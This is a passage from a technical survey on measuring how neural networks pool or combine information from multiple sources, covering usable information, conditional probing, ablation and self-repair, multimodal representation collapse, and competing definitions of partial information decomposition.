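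Their *usable information* therefore depends on a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes. It compares the lowest log loss that the family can reach without X and with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. The table shows the usable information, in bits, in layers that receive two independent bits coded as ±1.

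| Layer holds | About $a$, linear | About $b$, linear | Whether they differ, linear | Whether they differ, any probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ in separate units | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a + b$ in one unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| $a \times b$ in one unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe can distinguish a layer that has computed the exclusive-or of two bits from one that merely holds both bits, because the probe can't compute exclusive-or from the separate bits itself. A flexible probe can do that computation, so it gets the right answer from either layer. Running a linear probe on successive layers therefore shows where the network combines its sources.

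Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear predictors with bounded inputs and weights, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Their bound depends on the norms of the vectors, not directly on their number of dimensions. However, an estimate means little unless the researcher names the family of predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the same definition of usable information.

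### What a layer adds to a source

To find out whether a fused layer holds more about the target than source B does, one might probe both and subtract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show why this can mislead. If the layer holds exactly what B lacks, and lacks what B holds, the difference may be zero or negative. They instead give the baseline to both probes. With $R$ for the baseline and $\phi$ for the layer, they estimate

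$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi\to Y\mid R) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R,\phi)$$

The first probe receives $R$ joined to a block of zeros, and the second receives $R$ joined to $\phi$. The estimate is the drop in log loss from the first probe to the second. For the noisy copies with B as the baseline, the estimate in bits is as follows.

| Layer holds | Simple difference | Conditional probing |
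|---|---|---|
| B only | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.182 |
| A + B | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Simple subtraction gives the same result whether the layer holds only B or only A. Conditional probing separates the two cases.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to part-of-speech tags in ELMo, with the context-free word embedding as the baseline. From the first layer to the second, the simple difference fell from 0.20 bits to 0.16, while the conditional figure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word itself already supplied. For sentiment, the first layer's conditional figure (0.17) is below its simple difference (0.18). With perfect estimates it could not be lower, because the joint probe could ignore the baseline, so gaps of 0.01 bits are within the error.

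Conditional probing with a linear probe can underestimate or overestimate what A contributes. Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of A and B, and the layer holds only A. A linear probe can't compute the target from B and the layer, so the estimate is 0 bits instead of 1. Now suppose B consists of two bits, the target is whether they differ, and the layer has computed this from B alone. The estimate is then 1 bit beyond B, although A contributed nothing. Repeating the measurement with A shuffled at the network's input catches this second error, because the estimate stays at 1 bit.

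### Which feature survives training

Researchers began studying how simple networks use overlapping evidence before the current vision-language models existed. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, trained networks on small black-and-white images with two cues, the distribution of scattered pixels and a combination of three symbols. Either cue was enough to identify the class. The trained network scored 97.46% with both cues and 96.17% with the pixel pattern alone, but 33.26% with the symbols alone, which is about chance for three classes.

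Networks trained on one cue at a time needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the pattern and 849 to learn the symbols. When Wolnitza and Dellen made the pattern wrong in 23% of training images, the network learned both cues and scored 85.01% on symbols alone.

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on drawings in which two features, such as shape and color, predicted the label equally well, and then probed the networks for each feature. One feature was always much easier to recover than the other. Color was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some AlexNet layers, probes recovered the harder-to-recover feature less well than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

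They then trained a small network that could predict the label from either an easy feature or a more reliable hard one. The easy feature was linear in the input bits, while the hard one required an exclusive-or and matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. They recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, so decoding an easy feature is poor evidence that the network uses it.

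Features within one drawing are not separate sources, but a similar head start may explain why Xie and Alanwar's robot policy discarded the colored squares. In that case, the head start would come from pretraining rather than from random starting weights. To predict which source a network will discard, an experimenter should probe it before the new training begins.

A network can also learn both features but represent them unequally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output both an easy feature (the value of one input bit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others is odd). The networks computed both with perfect accuracy on new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the layer's two main directions of variation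 showed two clusters, separated only by the easy feature.

Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared only when the analysis also counted activity related to any pattern of the hard feature's four inputs. The network was therefore partly representing those inputs instead of the feature's value. Every measure based on variance, including Kleinman and colleagues' relative source variance, can mislead, because a source that changes the activations very little may still determine half of the network's output.

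### Probes for answers that ignore the image

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for internal signs that a vision-language model is answering without relying on the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so they labeled answers by the model's behavior. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar wording with and without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image.

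They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times and looked for cases where rewording flipped the label. This gave pairs of answers about the same picture with opposite labels. For radiology questions, linear probes trained on these pairs reached 75% accuracy on Ovis2.5-2B and 72% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the answer reached 62% and 59%, respectively.

Ben-Levi and colleagues say that probes trained on pairs beat this text baseline for every model, benchmark and site. Their appendix has an exception, in which the probe scored 63.3% and the baseline 66.7% for one set of Ovis activations on a medical benchmark with only 18 paired samples. On the larger dataset without pairing, the text baseline beat the linear probes of the main activations in every comparison, so probes trained without pairs may be picking up wording.

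The labels also limit what can be concluded from any probe's accuracy. The averager would be labeled mirage-like even though it uses B, and a model that declines to answer without an image may be cautious rather than dependent on the image. The probes show only that activations recorded with the image partly predict how the model would respond without it.

The probes that scored above 95% accuracy received the difference between the activations with and without the image. The same comparison defined the labels, so part of that accuracy comes from how the labels were made.

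Ben-Levi and colleagues also propose two kinds of mirage: answers based on textual habits and answers based on an imagined picture. Their main evidence is that the probes work better on radiology questions, whose text gives few clues to the answer. They describe this account as a hypothesis that would have to be tested by intervening on the model, and they call their central finding correlational.

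### Erasing a quantity and blocking a path

A layer can hold a quantity that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has one unit for $a$ and one for $b$, with output weights of 1 and 0. A probe recovers $b$ perfectly, but intervening on the second unit doesn't change the output, which shows that the network doesn't use $b$.

One intervention erases the decoded quantity. If a linear probe reads it along the direction $w$, and $\mu$ is the layer's average activation, the experimenter replaces each activation vector $h$ with

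$$h' = h - \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Erasing $w$ sets the activation along that direction to its average and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. Using zeros or values from other examples instead raises the same problems here as at the input. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network and compares the log-odds of its answers with and without the erasure. Repeating the test on a random direction with the same amount of variance shows how much of the change comes from disrupting the activation at all, rather than from removing $w$ in particular.

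An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the network ignores the quantity. If two units both hold $b$ and the probe reads only the first, erasing that unit leaves a perfect copy in the second. Training a new probe on the altered activations reveals this copy. Erasing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the network needs $b$ (*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*).

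Another intervention blocks the path between a source and the answer. At each layer of a transformer, every position gathers information from other positions, weighted by attention. An experimenter can set the attention weights from the image tokens to the answer's position to zero in chosen layers, leaving both inputs in place. If the answer doesn't change, the image's information may still have reached it through the question's tokens, so the experimenter has to block that route as well. Moving the block from early to late layers shows which layers transfer the image's information to the text positions.

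Applying this to Qwen3-VL-32B would test the labels in *Mirage Probes*. When the model gives the same answer with and without the image, one would run it with the image and block both routes from the image tokens. If the log-odds of the answer don't change, the model wasn't using the image. If they fall but the answer stays the same, the image was supporting the answer, as B does in the averager. Blocking couldn't distinguish textual habits from an imagined image, since neither depends on the real one. Telling them apart would require finding and erasing the imagined content.

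### When other components compensate

*Self-repair*, in which other components change their output to make up for an ablated one, can also hide the effect of an internal ablation. Suppose one attention head (a unit of attention with its own weights) copies the answer from the image, and a later head does so only when the first does not. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the answer. Only ablating both removes it.

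The interaction contrast is negative for the two heads, as it is for the averager's two sources. Measuring the second head's output before and after ablating the first distinguishes self-repair from ordinary duplication. The output stays the same if the second head was already contributing and increases if it is a backup head.

Some compensation happens without any backup, because transformers rescale activations to a standard size between layers. Suppose one head adds 3 units in the direction of the right answer, another adds 1, and everything else adds 3 units at right angles to that direction. The vector's length is 5, so the rescaled evidence for the answer is 4/5 = 0.8. If the length stayed at 5, removing the first head would reduce the evidence to 1/5 = 0.2. But the length falls to about 3.16, so the evidence is about 0.32. Rescaling has restored about a fifth of the expected loss of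 0.6.

Single ablations can therefore make every head that carries a source look unnecessary. Testing all combinations is impractical because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs alone. It is better to ablate groups that share a function, such as every connection from image tokens to later text across a span of layers. Ablating a large group does more general damage, so its effect should be compared with the effect of ablating a random group of the same size.

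### How a weaker source can collapse

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism by which networks come to discard a source. They study networks in which each source has its own encoder and a shared fusion network combines the results. In their account, training tends to compress the fusion network's features into few dimensions. Single neurons then carry features from several sources, so noise from a weak source ends up in the same neurons as useful signals from a strong one.

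A simplified case shows why this is harmful. Suppose the target is $y_A + y_B$, source A supplies $y_A$, and source B supplies $y_B + n$, where $n$ is noise. If another unit carries $n$ alone, the network can subtract it and recover $y_B$. If the only other unit carries $y_A + n$, the subtraction gives $y_B - y_A$, which removes the noise but gives $y_A$ the wrong sign. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that training resolves this conflict by suppressing the weak source, including its useful features.

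Their mathematics supports this less firmly than they suggest. They say that the chance of such sharing grows quadratically with the number of sources, but for $m$ sources with encoders of equal size, their lower bound simplifies to $1 - 1/m$, which rises only from 0.5 for two sources to 0.8 for five. Their theorem on interference assumes that at least one of two features is informative about the label, but also that the two features' mutual information with the label sums to zero. No such pair exists, because mutual information is never negative. They acknowledge that two further theorems assume every feature holds the same amount of unique information about the label.

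Most of the experiments use MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records that includes clinical notes, laboratory values, diagnoses and medications. The networks predict death within 90 days of discharge and readmission within 15 days. Chaudhuri and colleagues probed the encoder of the source that collapsed and compared it with an identical encoder that they also trained to predict the label directly. With a contrastive training method and two sources, the probe's lowest loss was 27.68 for the collapsed source's encoder and 7.97 for the comparison encoder. With five sources, the losses were 167.30 and 9.55.

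The weak source's encoder gets worse as sources are added. Shared neurons could be the reason, but the weak source may also get little training signal once the other sources have reduced the joint error. The second explanation is closer to Wu and colleagues' account of greedy learning.

To test directly for sharing, they trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which source it had learned from, then applied it to the fusion network. The classifier's average cross-entropy was 5.66 with ordinary training and 0.59 with their method. They interpret higher values as more sharing, but a classifier that is completely unsure between two sources has a cross-entropy of 0.69 in natural-log units. On that scale, 5.66 indicates confident mistakes and 0.59 is close to an even split.

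Their remedies give better evidence that something about the encoders matters. One trains the weak source's encoder to match the strong source's encoder, a form of *knowledge distillation*. The other, *explicit basis reallocation*, trains the encoders so that a second network can't predict which source an encoding came from. The table shows how well an existing model, MUSE, ranked patients by risk with each remedy, where 0.5 is chance.

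| Encoders | Death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| Distillation | 0.935 | 0.740 |
| Basis reallocation | 0.938 | 0.760 |

The gains are modest and, with several teachers, depend on the order in which they are used. Distilling from the weakest teacher to the strongest gave the 0.935 for death, while the reverse order gave 0.865, worse than no distillation.

Basis reallocation helped more when inputs were missing. In a test with four sources, replacing the missing ones with zeros gave a score of 0.511 for predicting death, averaged over the possible combinations of missing sources. Replacing them with an encoding from the most similar available source gave 0.783, nearly the same as the 0.784 from networks trained specifically for the remaining sources.

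If a network still works after losing a source, that is a sign of pooling. Both remedies make the encodings of different sources more alike, which helps one source stand in for another but may not preserve information found only in the weak source. Chaudhuri and colleagues also report that the fused representation became more similar to the weak source's encoding, but this would also happen if that encoding had become a copy of the strong source's. They could have checked by probing the fused layer for information found only in the weak source, such as a laboratory value missing from the notes and diagnoses.

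## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Chaudhuri and colleagues could have probed a fused layer for information that only the weak source carries, which raises the question of how much such information there is to find. Conditional mutual information doesn't answer this, because $I(B;Y\mid A)$ is 1 bit both when A and B supply separate parts of Y and when Y is their exclusive-or. B supplies that bit by itself in the first case, but only together with A in the second. Williams and Beer proposed *partial information decomposition* (PID) to distinguish such cases.

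### Three equations, four unknowns

PID splits what A and B reveal about Y into four amounts: redundant information (Red), information unique to A ($\mathrm{Un}_A$), information unique to B ($\mathrm{Un}_B$) and synergistic information (Syn). They have to add up to three quantities that ordinary information theory supplies:

$$I(A;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_A$$
$$I(B;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_B$$
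$$I(A,B;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_A + \mathrm{Un}_B + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Three equations can't fix four unknowns. Someone has to define one of the amounts, usually the redundancy, and the other three follow by subtraction. Two relations hold whatever the definition:

$$\mathrm{Red} - \mathrm{Syn} = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) - I(A,B;Y), \qquad I(B;Y\mid A) = \mathrm{Un}_B + \mathrm{Syn}$$

The difference between redundancy and synergy is the *co-information*. It equals the negative of the interaction contrast from the ablation tests, if one measures the contrast in bits and fits an ideal predictor for each cell. Conditional information can't separate the two cases above because, as the relation on the right shows, it is the sum of B's unique information and the synergy.

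If none of the four amounts may be negative, the redundancy has a limited range. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, build their comparison of definitions on this range. The redundancy can't be smaller than the co-information (or than zero, if the co-information is negative), and it can't be larger than what the weaker source supplies. For the four source pairs, in bits:

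| Source pair | Co-information | Possible redundancy | Possible synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate parts | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy copies | 0.096 | 0.096 to 0.278 | 0 to 0.182 |

For exact copies and exclusive-or, arithmetic alone gives the split. The other two pairs require a definition of the parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 definitions in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and find no consensus on which is best.

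### Four definitions of the missing piece

Williams and Beer start from the observation that two sources can supply the same average amount of information while being informative about different outcomes. They therefore measure what a source reveals about one outcome $y$ at a time, its *specific information*:

$$I(A;Y{=}y) = \sum_a p(a\mid y)\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} - \log_2\frac{1}{p(y\mid a)}\right]$$

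This is the average drop in surprise at $y$ that comes from learning A. For each outcome they take the smaller of the two sources' values, and then they average over outcomes:

$$\mathrm{Red}_{\min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\big\{I(A;Y{=}y),\ I(B;Y{=}y)\big\}$$

One of their examples, retold here with lamps, shows what this does. Y has three equally likely values. Lamp A lights only when Y is 2, and lamp B lights only when Y is 1. Each lamp alone supplies 0.918 bits on average, and together they identify Y, which takes 1.585 bits. When Y is 0, both lamps are dark, and each one narrows Y to two values, which supplies 0.585 bits. When Y is 1, lamp B identifies Y (1.585 bits), while lamp A narrows it to two values (0.585 bits). When Y is 2, the roles are reversed. The smaller amount is 0.585 bits for every value of Y, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each lamp therefore has 0.333 bits of unique information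 (0.918 − 0.585), and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergy.

The *minimum mutual information* rule, or MMI, skips the outcomes and takes the smaller of the two totals:

$$\mathrm{Red}_{\mathrm{MMI}} = \min\{I(A;Y),\ I(B;Y)\}$$

This rule treats everything the weaker source supplies as already contained in the stronger one. For the lamps, all 0.918 bits become redundant, neither lamp has any unique information, and the synergy doubles to 0.667 bits. Barrett introduced the rule for normally distributed variables. When the target is a single number, the rule gives the same answer for these variables as Williams and Beer's definition and the next definition, which has helped make it popular.

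Bertschinger and colleagues begin with unique information. (Their definition goes by the initials of its five authors, BROJA.) They reason from decisions: if someone who sees only B can do at least as well in every betting problem about Y as someone who sees only A, then A has nothing unique to offer. Whether this is so depends only on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other. So they consider every joint distribution $Q$ that keeps the real tables for (A, Y) and (B, Y), and take the one in which A adds least to B:

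$$\mathrm{Un}_A = \min_{Q}\ I_Q(A;Y\mid B)$$

Y determines both lamps, so only the real distribution fits the two tables. The minimum is therefore the actual conditional information, 0.667 bits for each lamp. That leaves 0.252 bits of redundancy and no synergy, so all three definitions give different answers for the lamps.

Pointwise definitions go a level below Williams and Beer's, to each single combination of values. For one combination, the information that A gives about Y is $h(a) - h(a\mid y)$, where $h$ stands for surprise, $-\log_2 p$. It is negative when A points to the wrong answer. Finn and Lizier's definition, one of several pointwise ones that Liardi and colleagues review, takes the minimum over the sources separately for the two terms and then averages over all combinations:

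$$\mathrm{Red}_{\mathrm{pt}} = \mathbb E\big[\min\{h(a),h(b)\}\big] - \mathbb E\big[\min\{h(a\mid y),h(b\mid y)\}\big]$$

The result can leave the range in the table above, and some of the four amounts can then be negative.

### The four source pairs decomposed

The table lists redundancy, the unique information from each source, and synergy, in that order. The last column is the bottom of the permitted range, where redundancy and synergy are as small as possible and at least one of them is zero. Van Santen and colleagues call this *zero overlap* and show that it matches the two-source version of Hi-Fi, a feature-importance method.

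| Source pair | Specific information | MMI | BROJA | Pointwise | Zero overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Separate parts | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Noisy copies | 0.278 / 0 / 0.182 | 0.278 / 0 / 0.182 | 0.278 / 0 / 0.182 | 0.598 / −0.320 / 0.502 | 0.096 / 0.182 / 0 |

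For the noisy copies, the first three definitions agree for different reasons. The two sources relate to Y in the same way, so their specific information is equal for each outcome, and so are their totals. BROJA uses a hypothetical distribution in which the two sources' errors always coincide. This distribution fits the two tables, and under it B adds nothing to what A provides about Y, so the unique information is zero. Critics say BROJA inflates the correlation between the sources, and it does so here because the real errors are independent.

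The negative number in the pointwise column comes from the 16% of cases where A is right and B is wrong. In these cases the redundant part is 0.68 bits, but B's total contribution is −1.32 bits because it misleads, so the part unique to B must be −2 bits. Averaged over all cases, this gives −0.32 bits. People who favor pointwise measures read such values as misinformation. But −0.32 bits is hard to use as a measure of how much a sensor that is right 80% of the time has to offer.

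### The gain from averaging counts as synergy

The noisy copies are the most important case for telling pooling from combining. The second copy only makes the first more reliable, which is pure pooling, yet under three of the definitions 0.182 of the pair's 0.461 bits, or 40%, is synergy.

If all 0.278 bits that each source supplies are counted as redundant, the unique parts are zero, and any information the pair adds must be counted as synergy. A positive synergy therefore doesn't show that a network has complementary content to combine, since two thermometers in one room will also produce it.

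The ideal log-odds for noisy copies are nevertheless a sum with no interaction. Synergy in the PID sense therefore differs from interaction in the sense of the earlier tests, although papers often use one as evidence of the other.

Van Santen and colleagues measured how common the mismatch is. They generated about 600 random cases with two binary sources and a binary target whose log-odds were always a sum of one term for A and one for B. Synergy as measured by MMI exceeded 1% of the total information in 86% of them. In 46% of the cases there was no net synergy, so all of the synergy measured by MMI came from its choice of definition. Over the whole set, that choice accounted for 68% of the measured synergy.

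Zero overlap avoids this and gives the noisy copies no synergy. But it instead assigns 0.182 bits of unique information to each source, even though the copies differ only in their independent errors. Calling this information "unique" is defensible, because each source does add that much to the other, but a reader could easily conclude that the sources carry information about different things.

Van Santen and colleagues also offer a quantity that does track interaction in the log-odds, the *connected information* $I^{(3)}$. It is the highest entropy that a joint distribution can have while matching the three two-way tables, for (A, Y), (B, Y) and (A, B), minus the entropy of the real distribution. If Y is binary and every combination of values can occur, $I^{(3)}$ is zero exactly when the log-odds of Y are additive in A and B. It is zero for the noisy copies and 1 bit for exclusive-or.

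$I^{(3)}$ also has a standard significance test. With $N$ examples, $2N\ln 2$ times the estimated $I^{(3)}$ follows a chi-squared distribution if the true value is zero, with one degree of freedom when all three variables are binary. In simulations with 2,000 examples, the test detected every interaction of about 0.01 bits or more and gave false positives in 3.5 to 7% of additive cases, compared with an intended 5%. The test needs an expected count of at least a few in every cell of the table, so it suits small discrete problems. Photographs and sentences need different estimators, which the next section covers.

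The answer depends on the scale, as it does with the additive projection. For an AND gate, where Y is 1 only when both bits are 1, zero overlap gives 0.19 bits of synergy. The specific-information, MMI and BROJA definitions all give 0.50 bits, but $I^{(3)}$ is zero. A network that adds the two bits and compares the sum with a threshold approaches AND as the noise in the comparison shrinks, and its log-odds stay additive throughout. Flipping the output of an exact AND gate 10% of the time instead raises $I^{(3)}$ to 0.077 bits. On the probability scale, the AND gate has an interaction even without noise.

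### The dispute over two independent bits

The definitions differ most in the separate-parts case, where Y is the pair of two independent bits. Specific information, MMI and the pointwise definition all give one bit of redundancy even though the sources are independent, while BROJA gives zero.

Harder and colleagues were the first to object to the full bit of redundancy. In their view, Williams and Beer's definition compares the *amount* of information two sources supply without testing whether it is the same information. They proposed the *identity property*, which requires that when the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between them. For independent bits, the redundancy must therefore be zero. Liardi and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this property with two processes that evolve over time and hardly affect each other. If the sources are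 the processes' past states and the target is their joint future, one would expect each past to carry unique information about its own future, with very little redundancy.

The defence of the full bit starts by relabeling the four values of Y as 1 to 4 instead of 00, 01, 10 and 11. This changes no probabilities, and information measures should not depend on names, but the labels no longer show the target as having two parts. If Y is 1, source A rules out 3 and 4, and source B rules out 2 and 4. If the only question is whether Y is 1, both sources have ruled out the same amount of probability that it isn't, and Finn and Lizier argue that in this sense they have provided the same information. The bits seem separate because we know how the target was built, which is not part of the distribution.

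Chicharro makes the opposite choice, accepting the intuition about separate parts and giving up the rule that names don't matter, since the makeup of the target may be what a researcher cares about.

Part of the trouble is that redundancy can't behave like ordinary information. Mutual information obeys a chain rule: one can measure what a source reveals about one part of the target, then what it reveals about the rest given that part, and add. Liardi and colleagues prove that no redundancy measure can do this and also meet Williams and Beer's basic requirements (the order of the sources doesn't matter, extra sources never increase redundancy, and a source's redundancy with itself is its mutual information). Two independent bits are enough for the proof. Let Z record whether A and B differ. Knowing Z and A is the same as knowing both bits, so one can build up the target in either order:

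- *Z, then A.* Neither source alone reveals anything about Z, so the redundancy so far is 0. Once Z is known, each source determines the other, and both reveal A completely. That adds 1 bit, for a total of 1.
- *A, then Z.* Source B reveals nothing about A, so the redundancy so far is 0. Once A is known, source A has nothing left to reveal. That adds 0, for a total of 0.

The two totals are the two sides' answers. Neither side has made an arithmetical mistake, and no further calculation will decide between them.

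When studying networks, though, there is a practical reason to side with Harder and colleagues. A network that takes the street from one source and the house number from the other is combining them, and a definition that counts some of this information as redundant wrongly suggests that the network could do without one source. MMI and specific information are therefore poor choices when the target has several parts, as a caption or a robot's movement does.

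Zero overlap also gives the answer that Harder and colleagues want, but for the wrong reason. Let A consist of two bits, $s$ and $u$, and B of $s$ and $v$, all independent. Let Y consist of $s$ and a bit that records whether $u$ and $v$ differ. Each source alone supplies 1 bit and the pair supplies 2, as with separate parts. But here one bit of Y is in both sources, and the other can be recovered only from the pair. The co-information is zero because this redundancy and synergy cancel, and zero overlap assigns 0 bits to each. MMI is right here but wrong about separate parts, because a rule that uses only those three totals must treat the two cases alike. BROJA, which uses the full tables, gets both right.

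Van Santen and colleagues propose a variant that handles both these cases and the noisy copies. It computes the co-information of the as-random-as-possible distribution described above, uses that as the redundancy if it is positive, and calculates the unique and synergistic information by subtraction. Noisy copies then have no synergy, separate parts have only unique information, and the last example has one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. The variant is new, and nobody has yet examined how it behaves when some combinations of values become very rare.

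Liardi and colleagues checked about twenty desirable properties across all the measures, and BROJA satisfied 16, the most of any. This is only weak support for BROJA, because the count treats every property as equally important. More usefully, they advise deciding first whether independent sources should count as redundant and whether negative amounts would mean anything for the question. With two sources, reporting the co-information and the full permitted range alongside the results from the chosen definition also takes little extra work. If a definition rules out negative amounts, positive co-information guarantees some redundancy and negative co-information guarantees some synergy.

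### Which variables go into the split

PID accepts any three variables, and the choice decides what the result is about.

A decomposition computed from the two sources and the true target describes the data. Every number in the tables above was computed this way, without using a network.

When the decomposition is applied to the two sources and the network's *output*, it describes the network's behavior only on the inputs tested. On exact copies, the copier, the averager and the switcher all output Y, so all three get 1 bit of redundancy. On noisy copies, the copier's output still shares 0.096 bits with B because B resembles A. This shared information counts as redundant under every nonnegative definition, even though the network never reads B. Redundancy between a source and an output is therefore not evidence that the network uses the source. Conditional information is more useful. Given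 A, B provides no further information about the copier's output, but it provides another 0.904 bits about the output of a network that adds both sources' log-odds.

Feeding in independent bits distinguishes the copier from the averager, even when the sources are exact copies in the real data. The copier's output then has 1 bit unique to A. If the averager outputs the plain mean, each source reveals 0.5 bits about it and the pair reveals 1.5, which implies at least 0.5 bits of synergy under any nonnegative definition. But independent sources can never have positive co-information, so choosing them rules out net redundancy in advance. On the exact copies it was built for, the same averager looks purely redundant. If the averager outputs only a sign and breaks ties at random, its output has the same probabilities as the random switcher's for every pair of inputs, so no decomposition of inputs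 and outputs can distinguish the two.

When the sources are neurons and the target is the label, the decomposition describes how a layer stores information. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, $a$ and $b$. A layer that keeps $a$ and $b in separate units has 1 bit of synergy between them. A later layer with one unit for the exclusive-or has 1 bit of unique information and no synergy. The synergy disappears once the network combines the inputs, so high synergy in a layer means that the network has not yet combined them.

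### Early measurements on trained networks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) made one of the first broad attempts to connect these quantities with what networks learn, in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. They used each pair of neurons in a layer as the sources and the joint state of the next layer as the target, then averaged over all pairs.

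The first experiments trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, either to compute exclusive-or or to copy the first of two inputs. Some networks were trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, at rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50%. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. This makes sense because a network can rely on information under dropout only if several neurons hold it.

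After training, Proca and colleagues removed neurons one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic ones did more damage, especially on exclusive-or, where performance fell quickly even in networks trained with dropout. On the copying task, networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone. Removing neurons provides stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but a neuron's synergy score may correlate with the total information it carries, which they list as one possible explanation of the damage.

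A second experiment used agents in a simulated 3D arena. The barriers around an agent encoded bits, and the exclusive-or of those bits determined whether the agent had to move forward or backward to find a reward. Synergy rose when training moved from two bits to three, although the agents never fully mastered the three-bit version. It stayed level when training only lengthened the platform, although the agents learned every length. The rise in synergy thus came from the additional source, not from difficulty alone.

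The claim about modalities is based on a third experiment. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, had to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. Two sets of input values represented two modalities. Proca and colleagues trained the networks on pairs of these tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. Two pairs used the same modality and four used different ones. Mixed training gave higher synergy and accuracy for the different-modality pairs, but the order made little difference for the same-modality pairs. With mixed training, networks that handled two modalities had more synergy than those that handled one.

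They conclude that synergy supports the integration of modalities. But by their own description, the network attends to one modality and ignores the other, depending on the task, so it is selecting between them, at least for the answer on any one trial. The experiment supports the claim that networks able to switch between two modalities have more synergy between pairs of neurons than networks that need only one, but it doesn't show that the switching networks merge evidence from both.

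Ehrlich and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition*, used the label as the target instead. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and they *quantized* the activations, so that each neuron could take only a few values and its probabilities could come from simple counting. Their measure, *representational complexity*, is roughly the number of neurons one has to read together to get at an average bit of information about the label. For two neurons it is

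$$\frac{\mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Syn}}{I(\text{neurons};\text{label})}$$

which is 1 when single neurons suffice and 2 when everything is synergy. Complexity fell from one hidden layer to the next and also fell over the course of training. This fits the exclusive-or example, in which the synergy vanishes once a single unit holds the answer. It doesn't contradict Proca and colleagues' rising synergy either, because their target was the next layer's state and not the label.

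However, the value depends on the underlying definition. If two neurons hold the noisy copies, their complexity is 1.40 under MMI and exactly 1 under zero overlap.

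## Estimating the split for large multimodal models

Every definition of partial information decomposition starts from a table that gives the probability of each combination of A, B and Y. For single bits or coarsely quantized neurons, one can fill in this table by counting. Counting fails with photographs because no two are identical. Each image occurs once, with one label, so it seems to determine that label perfectly even if the labels are random.

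Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, proposed two estimators for such data, and much of the later work on multimodal models builds on them. Both use the BROJA definition. Let $M$ be the smallest amount of information that the two sources together carry about Y in any joint distribution that keeps the real tables for (A, Y) and (B, Y). The four parts are then

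$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(A,B;Y) - M, \qquad \mathrm{Red} = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) - M$$
$$\mathrm{Un}_A = M - I(B;Y), \qquad \mathrm{Un}_B = M - I(A;Y)$$

An estimator therefore has to supply four numbers: the information from A, the information from B, the information from both, and $M$. Errors in these numbers carry over to the parts. If the estimate of $I(A,B;Y)$ is 0.1 bits too high, the synergy is also 0.1 bits too high.

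### Clusters and convex optimization

The first estimator, CVX, makes counting possible by grouping similar inputs.

1. Convert each input to a feature vector and sort each source's vectors into clusters, so that an image becomes a cluster number.
2. Count how often each cluster of A occurs with each label, and do the same for B.
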